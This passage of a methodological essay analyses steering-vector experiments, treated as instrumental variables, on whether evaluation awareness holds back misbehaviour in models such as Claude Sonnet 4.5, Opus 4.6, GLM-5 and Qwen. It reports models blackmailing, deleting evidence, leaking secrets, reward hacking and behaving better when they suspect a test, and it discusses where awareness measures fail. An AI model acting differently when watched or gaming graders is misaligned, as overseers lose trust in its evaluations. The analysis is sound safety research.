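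Steering raised misbehaviour from zero to one or a few cases on 50 prompts about sabotaging research, but misbehaviour stayed at zero on a test about financial crimes. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the same vectors, so Anthropic concludes that part but not all of the improvement during training came from evaluation awareness.

All fourteen vectors reduced the remarks, but some did not change misbehaviour at all, which looks like heterogeneity. The card plots both rates for every vector, which is most of what is needed to calculate Cochran's Q. As a rough illustration, suppose that every vector reduced the remarks equally and that the numbers of misbehaving answers were 9, 8, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and five zeros. These counts are invented, but they fit Anthropic's description. Q would be about 48 on 13 degrees of freedom, well above the significance threshold of 22.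 The vectors probably reduced the remarks by different amounts, which could explain part of the disagreement.

Anthropic considers two explanations. Some vectors may change only what the model says about tests, which would make its remarks a poor measure of the exposure. Or a vector may mix awareness with ethical behaviour, which would be horizontal pleiotropy. Anthropic thinks this is less likely because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour and the features don't seem to encode it.

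The results for the random features are hard to interpret because these features also lowered awareness. Suppose that each lowered it by a quarter as much as a vector that produced 4% misbehaviour. If the effect is proportional, each random feature should produce 1%. With 100 answers per feature, one feature could easily show no cases, but ten should produce about ten cases in total, and Anthropic saw none. Unless the random features barely lowered awareness, either misbehaviour appears only once most of the awareness has gone, or the chosen vectors also cause misbehaviour in some way other than lowering awareness.

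One transcript suggests what that route might be. In the scenario with the compliance scan, the unsteered model refused to delete the evidence and did not mention a test. When the researchers steered against a vector that contrasts testing with ordinary conversation, the model deleted the files. Anthropic reads this as a hint that unspoken awareness of being tested had held the model back. But the steered model also did not reason about the deletion, although it usually does when it misbehaves without steering. Anthropic says steering may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have degraded its reasoning.

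Anthropic also looked for the same relationship without steering, in 1,000 answers from the earlier snapshot. Among answers that did not mention a test, the activity of four of the features predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance. Awareness may therefore affect behaviour without steering, but these features explain little of that behaviour.

### Four vectors in Claude Opus 4.6

For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 card (February 2026), the researchers used only vectors made from contrasting prompts and added them at all layers. Two of the four vectors came from prompts by Hua, Qin and colleagues that describe the interaction as a test or as real use. The researchers also replaced the random-feature controls with pairs of sentences on unrelated subjects, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

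Only the vector that contrasts testing with conversation clearly increased misbehaviour in automated audits, where another model plays out risky scenarios. The increase was mainly in helping users with harmful requests and obeying harmful instructions from the operator. The other three vectors and the controls had much smaller effects. In separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero under every vector, although some vectors greatly reduced the model's remarks about being tested.

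Anthropic adds a caveat that applies even if the exclusion restriction holds. Checking whether a request is a test may help the model recognise misuse. If so, suppressing that check would make the model more compliant with harmful requests. But a real criminal's request would trigger the same check in deployment and harm would be prevented there too, so the steered model would behave worse than the deployed one.

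The near-zero results are reassuring only if steering removed the awareness. Anthropic checked this on the blackmail test with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The oracle described the activations at 50 random tokens from each answer, and the researchers counted the model as aware if any description mentioned a test. Steering nearly eliminated the model's stated remarks about being tested, but the rate of awareness by the oracle measure stayed fairly high.

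Perhaps the vector left much of the awareness intact, in which case the lack of blackmail shows little about how an unsuspecting model would behave. The oracle could also be wrong. If it mistakenly mentioned a test for 2% of tokens, it would flag 64% of answers from a model with no suspicion, because it reads 50 tokens from each and a single mention is enough to flag an answer.

### The bookshelf vector in GLM-5

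A team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the Opus 4.6 method on the blackmail test with GLM-5, a large open model. The results below come from Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the team's post.

One of the team's control vectors came from two sentences about a woman placing a book on the top or the bottom shelf. Steering toward the bottom shelf usually led GLM-5 to commit blackmail. Steering toward the top shelf stopped the blackmail and often made the model remark that it was being tested. This vector affected blackmail about as much as the vector made from Hua and colleagues' prompts. Other unrelated vectors also had large effects, some raising blackmail and some lowering it, and stronger steering did not always have a larger effect. The team still believes Anthropic's experiments probably reveal models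 that behave better when tested, but thinks the claim needs more work.

General damage to the model is a poor explanation for the bookshelf result. If adding any vector caused blackmail by confusing the model, steering toward the top shelf should have caused it too. The team also checked that steering had not ruined the model's performance on mathematics and tool use.

More likely, the vector is not as irrelevant as it seems. "Top" and "bottom" also suggest high and low status, or good and bad, and the subtraction puts all of those associations into the vector. A simple check would be to build a vector from sentences about the left and right shelves instead. The result also weakens Anthropic's argument that its own prompt pairs are unlikely to encode ethical behaviour because they do not mention it, since the sentences about shelves do not mention it either.

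The random vectors in the study of 67 behaviours, by contrast, had almost no effect. A vector made from the difference between two sentences is a more demanding control than a random one, because it lies along directions that the model uses when it processes text.

Researchers also need to report the effect of each control vector separately. The sign of a control vector is arbitrary (a shelf vector, for example, could point from the bottom shelf to the top or the reverse), so the effects of many unrelated vectors can average out to zero even if each one is large. Researchers should instead compare the size of the intended vector's effect with the spread of the controls' effects.

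### When a control vector becomes an instrument

A negative control should leave the exposure alone. The bookshelf vector changed how often GLM-5 remarked on being tested, so it fails this requirement if the remarks reflect awareness. What a control vector can show depends on both of its effects:

| Effect on awareness | Effect on misbehaviour | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Steering at this strength does not by itself cause misbehaviour |
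| None | Some | Steering can reach misbehaviour by a route that bypasses awareness |
| Some | Some | The vector is a further instrument, and its ratio estimate can be compared with the others |
| Some | None | Evidence against an effect of awareness, unless a second route cancels it |

The bookshelf vector is therefore not direct evidence against Anthropic's inference and may even support it, because less awareness again went with more blackmail. The vector's odd label does not disqualify it as an instrument.

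The ratio estimates would be more informative. Suppose an intended vector lowers the rate of remarks by 40 percentage points and raises blackmail by 30, a ratio of −0.75. If the bookshelf vector lowers remarks by 20 points and also raises blackmail by 30, its ratio is −1.5. At least one of the vectors would then probably affect blackmail by a second route, provided the remarks measure awareness equally well under both. Equal ratios would fit the inference better, although both vectors could still act on a hidden trait such as general caution. Smith does not give the rates needed to calculate the real ratios.

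An experimenter could go further and use dozens of unrelated sentence pairs as instruments. Nobody designed them to affect awareness, so their accidental side effects should differ. But this does not guarantee the InSIDE assumption. For small doses, suppose that a vector v changes awareness by a · v, and changes misbehaviour through other routes by b · v, where a and b are fixed directions in the model. If the vectors point in random directions, the error of the IVW estimate approaches

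(a · b) / (a · a)

This is zero only if a and b are perpendicular. If the model represents "this is a test" and "be careful" in overlapping directions, even random vectors will tend to change both together. Cochran's Q would usually detect the problem, because each vector would mix the two effects in a different proportion. Adding more random vectors would not remove the error.

### What the model says and what it recognises

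Both Anthropic and the GLM-5 team mostly measured awareness by what the model said. Let s be the share of answers that mention a test, and m the rate of misbehaviour among the rest. Answers that mentioned a test and also misbehaved were very rare in Anthropic's data from the earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, so the overall rate of misbehaviour is approximately

(1 − s)m

A vector that changes only s has a ratio estimate of −m. A vector can also change m, and so affect misbehaviour without going through the remarks, though perhaps still through unspoken awareness.

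Sonnet 4.5's highest misbehaviour rate, 8–9%, could have arisen without any change in m. If m had always been 8%, there would still have been about a 19% chance of seeing no misbehaviour in the 20 or so unsteered answers that did not mention a test. Steering could then have raised the overall rate by removing the remarks about testing, or whatever lay behind them.

Suppose that a vector stops the model from mentioning tests but leaves it just as aware of them. In an invented example, half of the unsteered answers mention a test and never include blackmail, while 60% of the others do, so the overall rate is 30%. The vector removes the remarks and leaves the overall rate at 30%. Since no answer now mentions a test, m falls from 60% to 30%. The ratio estimate is zero, and a researcher might conclude that awareness does not matter, although it was preventing half of the blackmail.

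Smith reports that a vector could make GLM-5 mention tests less often and also reduce misbehaviour among the answers that did not mention them. Silencing would produce this pattern, but it could not by itself explain a fall in the overall rate of misbehaviour. Silencing could also explain why some vectors in Sonnet 4.5 reduced mentions of tests without affecting misbehaviour. Q would then be large even though no vector had a second route. Geneticists had the same kind of problem when they measured the enzyme EC-SOD in the blood instead of the artery walls.

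There is good evidence that models can recognise tests without mentioning them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned tests spontaneously only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5, so it would seem less aware if judged by its remarks alone. The Institute had already found that a preview version of Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, although both models could tell tests from real use when asked. Asking is also an imperfect measure, because the question can prompt the suspicion. Anthropic writes that a lack of remarks about being tested is "far from enough" to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

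Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared six open models' remarks about being tested with their activations. At its best layer, a direction built from Hua and colleagues' prompts separated test prompts from real users' messages fairly well in every model. But its correlation with the remarks never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well.

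The correlations are low partly because the models rarely mentioned tests. The share of answers showing any sign of awareness ranged from 0.17% in one model to 6.1% in another. A new calculation shows that even a perfect predictor of such rare events could reach a rank correlation of only about 0.07 in the first model and 0.41 in the second. The study therefore shows that the remarks are an insensitive measure, but it is weaker evidence that they are unrelated to the internal signal. In the four models that Heidari and colleagues steered, pushing along the same direction did make the remarks more frequent.

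### Models with a known answer

Nobody knows how Claude would behave if it were certain it wasn't being tested, so we can't check whether steering reproduces that behaviour. Hua and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model to behave in a known way in deployment. According to Donnelly and colleagues, the model learned to write type hints (labels for the kinds of data in a program) during evaluations but not in deployment, and to treat any contact with a fictional evaluation company as an evaluation. Steering it toward deployment reduced the type hints, as it should.

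This shows that steering can reveal a dependence on awareness where one exists, but not how often it wrongly suggests one. To check for such errors, researchers could train a second model to write type hints everywhere. A vector that removed them from this model too would be affecting type hints by some route other than awareness. The bookshelf vector would be worth trying on both models. Type hints are also easier to interpret than blackmail, because a model that has merely become careless might well commit blackmail but has no obvious reason to treat its type hints differently in tests.

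Donnelly and colleagues built a model that allows a more direct check of the exposure. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it believed that it was being tested, and not to mention the test in words. They then tried to change its belief in two ways, with an extra sentence in the system prompt and with a vector made from Hua and colleagues' prompts. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the symbol:

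| Prompts | Unsteered | Told it is not a test | Steered toward real use | Told it is a test | Steered toward a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 0.1 | 90.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 99.9 | 0.5 | 79.1 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 63.2 | 0.9 | 37.9 | 83.3 | 62.6 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 94.3 | 40.8 |
| WildChat (real users' messages) | 14.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 62.1 | 37.5 |

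Steering toward real use almost eliminated the symbol on harmful requests but hardly changed it on exam questions. The relevance condition can therefore hold for one set of prompts and nearly fail for another. If misbehaviour stays at zero on prompts that look a lot like tests, the vector may have been too weak to remove evaluation awareness.

The same vector was almost useless for detecting awareness. Donnelly and colleagues used activations from just before the model began reasoning to try to predict which answers would contain the symbol. The vector's median score across four sets of prompts was 0.485, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their best trained probe scored 0.66. The best activation oracle scored only 0.63, which casts doubt on the oracle-based measure of awareness in Opus 4.6.

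However, § may mark a narrower kind of awareness than the one that matters for blackmail. It tended to appear on prompts where the original model had remarked on exam-style questions (a correlation of 0.42), but not on prompts where the model had suspected the purpose of a request (−0.09), so an oracle that fails to detect "this is an exam" might still detect "this is a trap".

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* describes an attempt to split the usual steering vector, in a model trained to behave differently in evaluations, into directions for recognising the situation and directions for choosing an action. This separates the exposure (recognition) from a possible second route, because a vector that contains the action part can change behaviour without changing what the model recognises. Steering with a recognition direction increased the evaluation behaviour without a proportional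 increase in remarks about being evaluated, so awareness can affect behaviour without being verbalised.

The same researchers tried nine kinds of vector on Kimi-K2.5, a large open model. Of the four copied from the Claude system cards, only the contrast between fiction and reality worked, and it changed harmfulness along with awareness. A new vector, called a nudge, could raise or lower awareness, but it reduced harm at every strength. Its ratio estimate therefore has one sign when it raises awareness and the opposite sign when it lowers awareness. If the vector affected harm only through awareness, lowering awareness should have increased harm, so it must also affect harm in some other way, unless the model's remarks misrepresent its awareness. A researcher who had used only this vector to suppress awareness would have concluded that awareness made the model more harmful.

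Even a perfect vector might have different effects in different models. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering test awareness significantly affected safety, but that the effects varied between models.

### Controls matched for lost capability

A defender of Anthropic's inference could reply that better controls would be enough to support it. Researchers could pick unrelated vectors that lower the model's scores on ordinary tasks as much as the awareness vector does. If these vectors cause less misbehaviour than the awareness vector, lost capability cannot explain the difference.

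Anthropic's experiments with Sonnet 4.5 did not include such controls. The random features had the same length as the chosen features, but features of the same length can do different amounts of damage. The sentence-pair vectors varied in length, so the random features did not match them even in length. The evidence is better for Opus 4.6, where the awareness vectors had no significant effect on the model's accuracy on two sets of biology questions.

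Matching the vectors on capability would control for damage, but the bookshelf vector does not seem to work by damaging the model. A model steered with it could pass any mathematics test and still resort to blackmail. A capability score is also weak evidence of whether the model stops to consider consequences, and the deleted files in the Sonnet 4.5 transcript are a reason to doubt that it does. It would help to also match the vectors on a more relevant behaviour, such as how often the model warns a user before running a destructive command in an ordinary coding task.

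With ten controls, an awareness vector that is no different from them still has a one in eleven chance of having the largest effect. Reducing that chance to 5% requires at least 19 controls. If some controls also change awareness, part of their effect on misbehaviour may come from that change, and comparing the intended vector with them would then understate the effect of awareness. A multivariable regression that includes each vector's effects on both awareness and capability would avoid this, but only with a much better measure of awareness than the model's remarks.

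### Newer models and simpler instruments

Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview still had a section on suppressing evaluation awareness, and another on measuring awareness that the model doesn't express.

Anthropic reports a different measure for Claude Mythos 5.2, which was released in November 2026 together with Fable 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript, and a judge scores the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5.

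This measure does not depend on the model's statements. But it combines the exposure with its effect, because awareness that changed nothing scores below 6, so it cannot serve as the exposure in a ratio estimate. It also does not show whether the model's choices became better or worse. cheema's main criticism is that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changes behaviour.

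Researchers can also change awareness without a steering vector. Donnelly and colleagues cite two studies that edited a model's reasoning to add or remove statements about being tested. One found that this changed how often models took covert actions, while the other found at most small effects on the answers.

A sentence in the prompt is an even simpler instrument. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a honeypot task saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This result comes from one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

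A sentence in the prompt cannot damage the model as a vector can, so any second route is likely to differ from the vector's. If steering and prompting gave similar ratio estimates, that would be better evidence than agreement among many vectors from the same pipeline. But the sentence may have a second route too, because it mentions the agent's behaviour and could remind the model to behave well. A control sentence could say that the environment records agent behaviour for billing. If it cut cheating as much as the original sentence did, without making the model any more likely to think it was in a test, the reminder would be a better explanation than evaluation awareness.

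## One vector about who grades the answer

Few steering studies publish how several related vectors and a random control change the same behaviours. A reader's comment on *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* gives a few such figures. The post describes a vector for the open model Qwen3.6-27B that seems unrelated to morality. The researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but in one a script will check the answer against the correct one, and in the other a person will read the answer and rate its quality. The researchers recorded activations at the end of each prompt, took the difference of means at layer 36, and added it at every token. Positive doses push the model toward the automated grader and negative doses toward the human one.

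### What the vector changed

| Test | Toward an automated grader | Toward a human grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can kill a man named Kyle | more often | less often |
| Agent can leak company secrets | more often | less often |
| Agent can blackmail someone | slightly less often | no clear change |
| Text adventures: killing, physical harm, seeking power | more | less |
| Text adventures: deception, manipulation | less | more |
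| TruthfulQA: correct answers | fewer | more, at moderate doses |
| Chess against a very strong engine: cheating | no clear change | less |
| Sycophancy | lower or unchanged | higher |
| Refusing harmful requests | no clear change | no clear change |

In one text adventure, a vampire charges at the player with a sword. With a positive dose, the model shot the vampire, reasoning that a shot to the head is the safest choice in such games. With a negative dose, it charmed the vampire. On TruthfulQA, the model sometimes worked out the right answer and then gave a common misconception because it thought a trivia test would mark that as correct. Positive doses made this more common. They also lowered the model's scores for agreeableness and openness on everyday questions and raised its score for Machiavellianism.

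The vector also affected reward hacking, getting a high score without doing the task as intended. In School of Reward Hacks, a set of tasks each with a grading rule, negative doses led the model to give better answers but get lower scores. In a coding test, the researchers had accidentally left the published fixes where the model could find them. The model searched for them in 6 of 100 attempts when steered toward a human grader, 11 without steering, and 15 when steered toward an automated grader.

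But on ImpossibleBench, where the model can pass the tests only by cheating, steering toward a human grader made it cheat more. The model usually explained at length what it had done and why. The researchers guess that it expected the user to read the explanation, which would make the cheating less harmful.

Lost ability does not explain these results well. Steering in either direction slightly reduced accuracy in a mathematics competition, and the researchers found no significant difference in coding performance between the two directions.

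### A change of character, or a change of audience

The researchers think the vector shifts the model toward a different character. An earlier post, *RL creates split personas*, explains the idea. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that score well. If a model can score well by cheating, it learns a general lesson, that cheating is fine, and a conditional one, that cheating is fine in situations like this one. Other training tasks cancel the general lesson, but part of the conditional one survives. The model then behaves well in most contexts but ruthlessly in those that resemble automatically graded tasks. The post offers no new experiments and calls the idea far from proven.

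A simpler explanation is that the vector represents what will earn a reward. That would explain terse answers and more reward hacking when a script does the grading, and warmth and flattery when a person does. The researchers object that it isn't obvious that any automated grader would reward killing Kyle.

Readers raised several other possibilities:

- **The word "human".** Qwen may associate humans with honesty and cooperation, so pushing away from a human grader pushes away from both. The researchers tested this with a vector made from prompts with a human grader and prompts with no grader. Steering toward the human grader reduced killing and leaking, but steering away from it did not increase them. However, steering away from it also removes the idea of being graded at all, which could hide an increase.
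- **Machines in general.** The vector may simply make the model more robotic. One reader suggested comparing it with a vector about whether a person or a program calculated a number. The researchers reply that a contrast between two kinds of automated grader also changed some of the behaviours in preliminary tests.
- **No stakes.** A script may suggest that nothing real depends on the answer, so the model plays to win. The prompts could say that the results will affect real people, which would test this.
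- **Hindsight.** A theory with split characters can explain almost any result by adding another split. The reader who raised this also doubts that larger models generalise through such extreme characters.

The exceptions strengthen the last objection. A ruthless character should deceive and blackmail more, yet deception fell and blackmail did not rise. One of the researchers suggests that a model can't manipulate a script the way it can a person. That may be right, but it relies partly on the explanation based on rewards.

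Nobody has reported whether the steered model believes that a script will grade it. One of the researchers says that Qwen does not often reason explicitly about the grader, so the relevance condition remains unchecked for the trait the vector is named after.

### Splitting the vector in two

One commenter noticed that the prompts vary two things at once: who grades the answer, and whether the grader rewards correctness or overall quality. The commenter wrote new prompts for all four combinations of machine or human (M or H) and correctness or quality (C or Q), and used them with 48 tasks. The average activations give two directions:

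who grades = [(MC − HC) + (MQ − HQ)] / 2

what is rewarded = [(MC − MQ) + (HC − HQ)] / 2

Their sum is MC − HQ, the original contrast. The original vector had a cosine similarity of 0.66 with the first direction and 0.76 with the second, so it contains a good deal of both. Its cosine with a contrast between ruthless and ethical instructions was only 0.02. The commenter concludes that it contains no strong "bad disposition", but a vector can strongly change a trait while being perpendicular to that trait's own vector, as happened with the personality vectors.

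The commenter then removed each direction's overlap with the other and steered with what remained. The control was a random Gaussian vector of the same length as the original vector. The table shows the results at strengths −0.3 and +0.3. Murder and leaking are measured as rates, and the reward-hacking gap is presumably an answer's score under the stated grading rule minus its general quality.

| Vector | Murder | Leaking | Reward-hacking gap | TruthfulQA |
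|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.14 → 0.84 | 0.34 → 0.92 | 5 → 32 | 0.881 → 0.796 |
| Who grades | 0.32 → 0.74 | 0.82 → 0.90 | 8 → 30 | 0.876 → 0.832 |
| What is rewarded | 0.22 → 0.92 | 0.38 → 0.92 | 11 → 16 | 0.863 → 0.825 |
| Random | 0.54 → 0.36 | 0.94 → 0.48 | 17 → 14 | 0.853 → 0.857 |

The commenter thinks murder and leaking depend on what is rewarded, while reward hacking, truthfulness and personality depend on who grades. The best support comes from the results at ±0.1, where the who-grades vector raised the reward-hacking gap by 11 points and left murder and leaking at 0.72 in both directions. If a single character were behind all the effects, they should have risen together. The division is less clear at ±0.3, because the who-grades vector also raised murder by 0.42, and the two parts lowered TruthfulQA scores by nearly the same amount.

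For some personality traits, the two parts have opposite effects. The unsteered model scored 34 out of 100 for Machiavellianism. At +0.3, the who-grades vector raised this to 44 and the what-is-rewarded vector lowered it to 27. The original vector left it at 34, so this part of the original finding did not reappear at that dose. The original vector did raise power-seeking from 19 to 33, but the random vector also raised it, to 24.

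### If reward hacking caused leaking

These figures are enough for a small test of the claim that reward hacking makes a model more willing to leak secrets. Neither the researchers nor the commenter made this claim, and the calculations below are new. The reward-hacking gap is the exposure and leaking is the outcome.

| Vector | Change in gap | Change in leaking | Ratio estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
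| Original | +27 | +0.58 | 0.021 |
| Who grades | +22 | +0.08 | 0.004 |
| What is rewarded | +5 | +0.54 | 0.108 |

The ratio for the what-is-rewarded vector is unreliable because the vector is a weak instrument. It moved the gap by only 5 points, and the random vector moved it by 3 in the other direction, so much of the 5 could be noise. At ±0.1 the what-is-rewarded vector lowered the gap by 3 while raising leaking by 0.42, which makes the ratio negative (−0.14).

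The other two ratios still disagree. At 0.021 per point, the who-grades vector should have raised leaking by 0.47, but leaking rose by only 0.08. The comment gives no standard errors, but every rate for murder and leaking is a multiple of 0.02, which would fit 50 runs per cell. Each change in leaking would then have a standard error of 0.07 to 0.08, and Cochran's Q for these two vectors would be 17.7 on 1 degree of freedom. A value that large would occur by chance about three times in 100,000. Allowing for an error of 3 points in each change in the gap would lower Q only to about 13.

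Even with the what-is-rewarded vector left out, its effects remain in the data because the original vector contains it. Subtracting the who-grades vector's effects from the original vector's leaves 5 points on the gap and 0.50 on leaking, almost exactly what the what-is-rewarded vector did on its own. The table therefore contains at most two separate instruments, and the apparent disagreement between the original and who-grades vectors is largely the effect of the what-is-rewarded vector.

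The effects may not always add up. At ±0.1, the two parts changed leaking by 0 and 0.42, but the original vector changed it by only 0.16. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives a more extreme example, in which two vectors each steer toward one task but together steer toward an unrelated one. Hewitt also trained a single vector that steers toward four different tasks at four different doses. Hewitt built these vectors to show that such effects are possible, and a difference of means may behave better, but a ratio measured at one dose still may not hold at another.

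### What the random vector does to the test

The random vector lowered the leaking rate steadily as the dose rose, from 0.94 at −0.3 to 0.78 at −0.1, 0.62 at +0.1 and 0.48 at +0.3. With 50 runs per cell, the total drop of 0.46 is almost six standard errors, which is too large to be sampling noise. The commenter considers the murder and leaking results robust only at ±0.1. For leaking, even that range seems too wide, because the random vector changed the rate by 0.16 there, as much as the original vector did.

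The random vector barely changed the gap, so it must affect leaking by a route that bypasses reward hacking, at least as the gap measures it. Q therefore correctly detected a second route. But if even a random vector can affect leaking by such a route, finding one is little evidence about graders in particular.

Suppose that every vector of this length has an unrelated effect on leaking, typically about 0.46 in either direction. Adding this to the standard errors reduces Q from 17.7 to 0.4. If the typical effect were only 0.2, Q would be about 2, still below the threshold of 3.8. One random vector is far too few to tell whether 0.46 or 0.2 is closer to the typical effect.

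The result also depends on the choice of dose and outcome. These are the values of Q for the original and who-grades vectors, counting only the error from 50 runs per cell:

| Strength | Leaking | Murder |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 | 2.0 | 8.4 |
| ±0.3 | 17.7 | 2.0 |

A researcher would find a second route for leaking only at the strong dose, and for murder only at the gentle one. MR-Egger does not help either. For leaking, an unweighted line through the three vectors at ±0.3 has an intercept of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.48, so it cannot be distinguished from zero.

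### How many runs and how many vectors

More runs reduce the error in each vector's measured effect, which can be large in small samples. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports how often a model lied when steered along a reward-hacking direction, with 20 samples per dose in each of six scenarios. In one scenario, the rate rose from 45% without steering to 65% at a dose of +8, but the 90% intervals overlapped (28–63% and 47–80%). Using many doses made the trend clearer in that scenario, where the correlation between dose and lying was 0.89, but in another scenario the correlation was 0.07.

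Suppose two vectors raise the reward-hacking gap equally, and a researcher wants to know whether they also raise leaking equally. With 50 runs at each dose and rates near one half, the researcher would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.40 between the two increases in leaking. With 200 runs at each dose, the difference detectable with the same probability would be about 0.20, and with 800 runs about 0.10.

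That comparison takes each vector as it is. Estimating the effect of reward hacking on leaking also requires enough vectors to average out their unrelated effects. If each vector raises the gap by about the same amount, the number required is roughly

J = (2.8/Δ)² × (τ² + 0.5/n)

Here Δ is the change in leaking that a typical vector would cause through reward hacking, τ is the typical size of its unrelated effect, and n is the number of runs at each of the two doses. The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% threshold. With Δ = 0.25 and τ = 0.46, the requirements are:

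| Runs at each dose | Vectors | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33 | 660 |
| 50 | 28 | 2,800 |
| 200 | 27 | 10,800 |

Using many vectors with few runs each therefore takes far fewer runs in total than using a few vectors with many runs each. These totals cover only leaking, and the researcher must also measure the gap well enough to know that every vector moves it.

The spread τ matters far more than the number of runs. If τ were 0.2 instead of 0.46, fewer than ten vectors with 50 runs at each dose would be enough. A sensible first step would be to measure about 20 control vectors. This would take 2,000 runs and estimate τ to within about a third. Some of the controls should come from unrelated sentence pairs, like the bookshelf vector in GLM-5.

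The MR-Egger intercept requires many more vectors. Suppose their effects on the gap are spread evenly between 5 and 35 points, and every vector also adds 0.2 to leaking by a second route. Detecting that second route four times out of five would take about 325 vectors with 10 runs at each dose, or 6,500 runs. Ong and colleagues collected far more answers than that, so the number is not unreasonable, although running an agent through a scenario takes more compute than generating a single answer.

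All these figures assume that the vectors' unrelated effects are independent of one another and of their effects on the gap. Vectors built from the same four grading statements would not meet that condition, however many there were. The researcher could build some vectors from examples of reward hacking, others from descriptions of characters, and others from unrelated sentence pairs that happen to change the gap. Even then, a readiness to treat everything as a game could still act as the hidden trait does in case D.

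A smaller experiment could test the claim about leaking more directly. At ±0.1, the who-grades vector raised the gap without changing leaking, but with 50 runs at each dose, the true change could have been as large as 0.18 in either direction. With 400 runs at each dose, that margin would shrink to about 0.06. If leaking still did not change, reward hacking could cause leaking only if a second route cancelled its effect. A vector built from different texts that raised the gap by the same amount would be unlikely to cancel the effect in exactly the same way.
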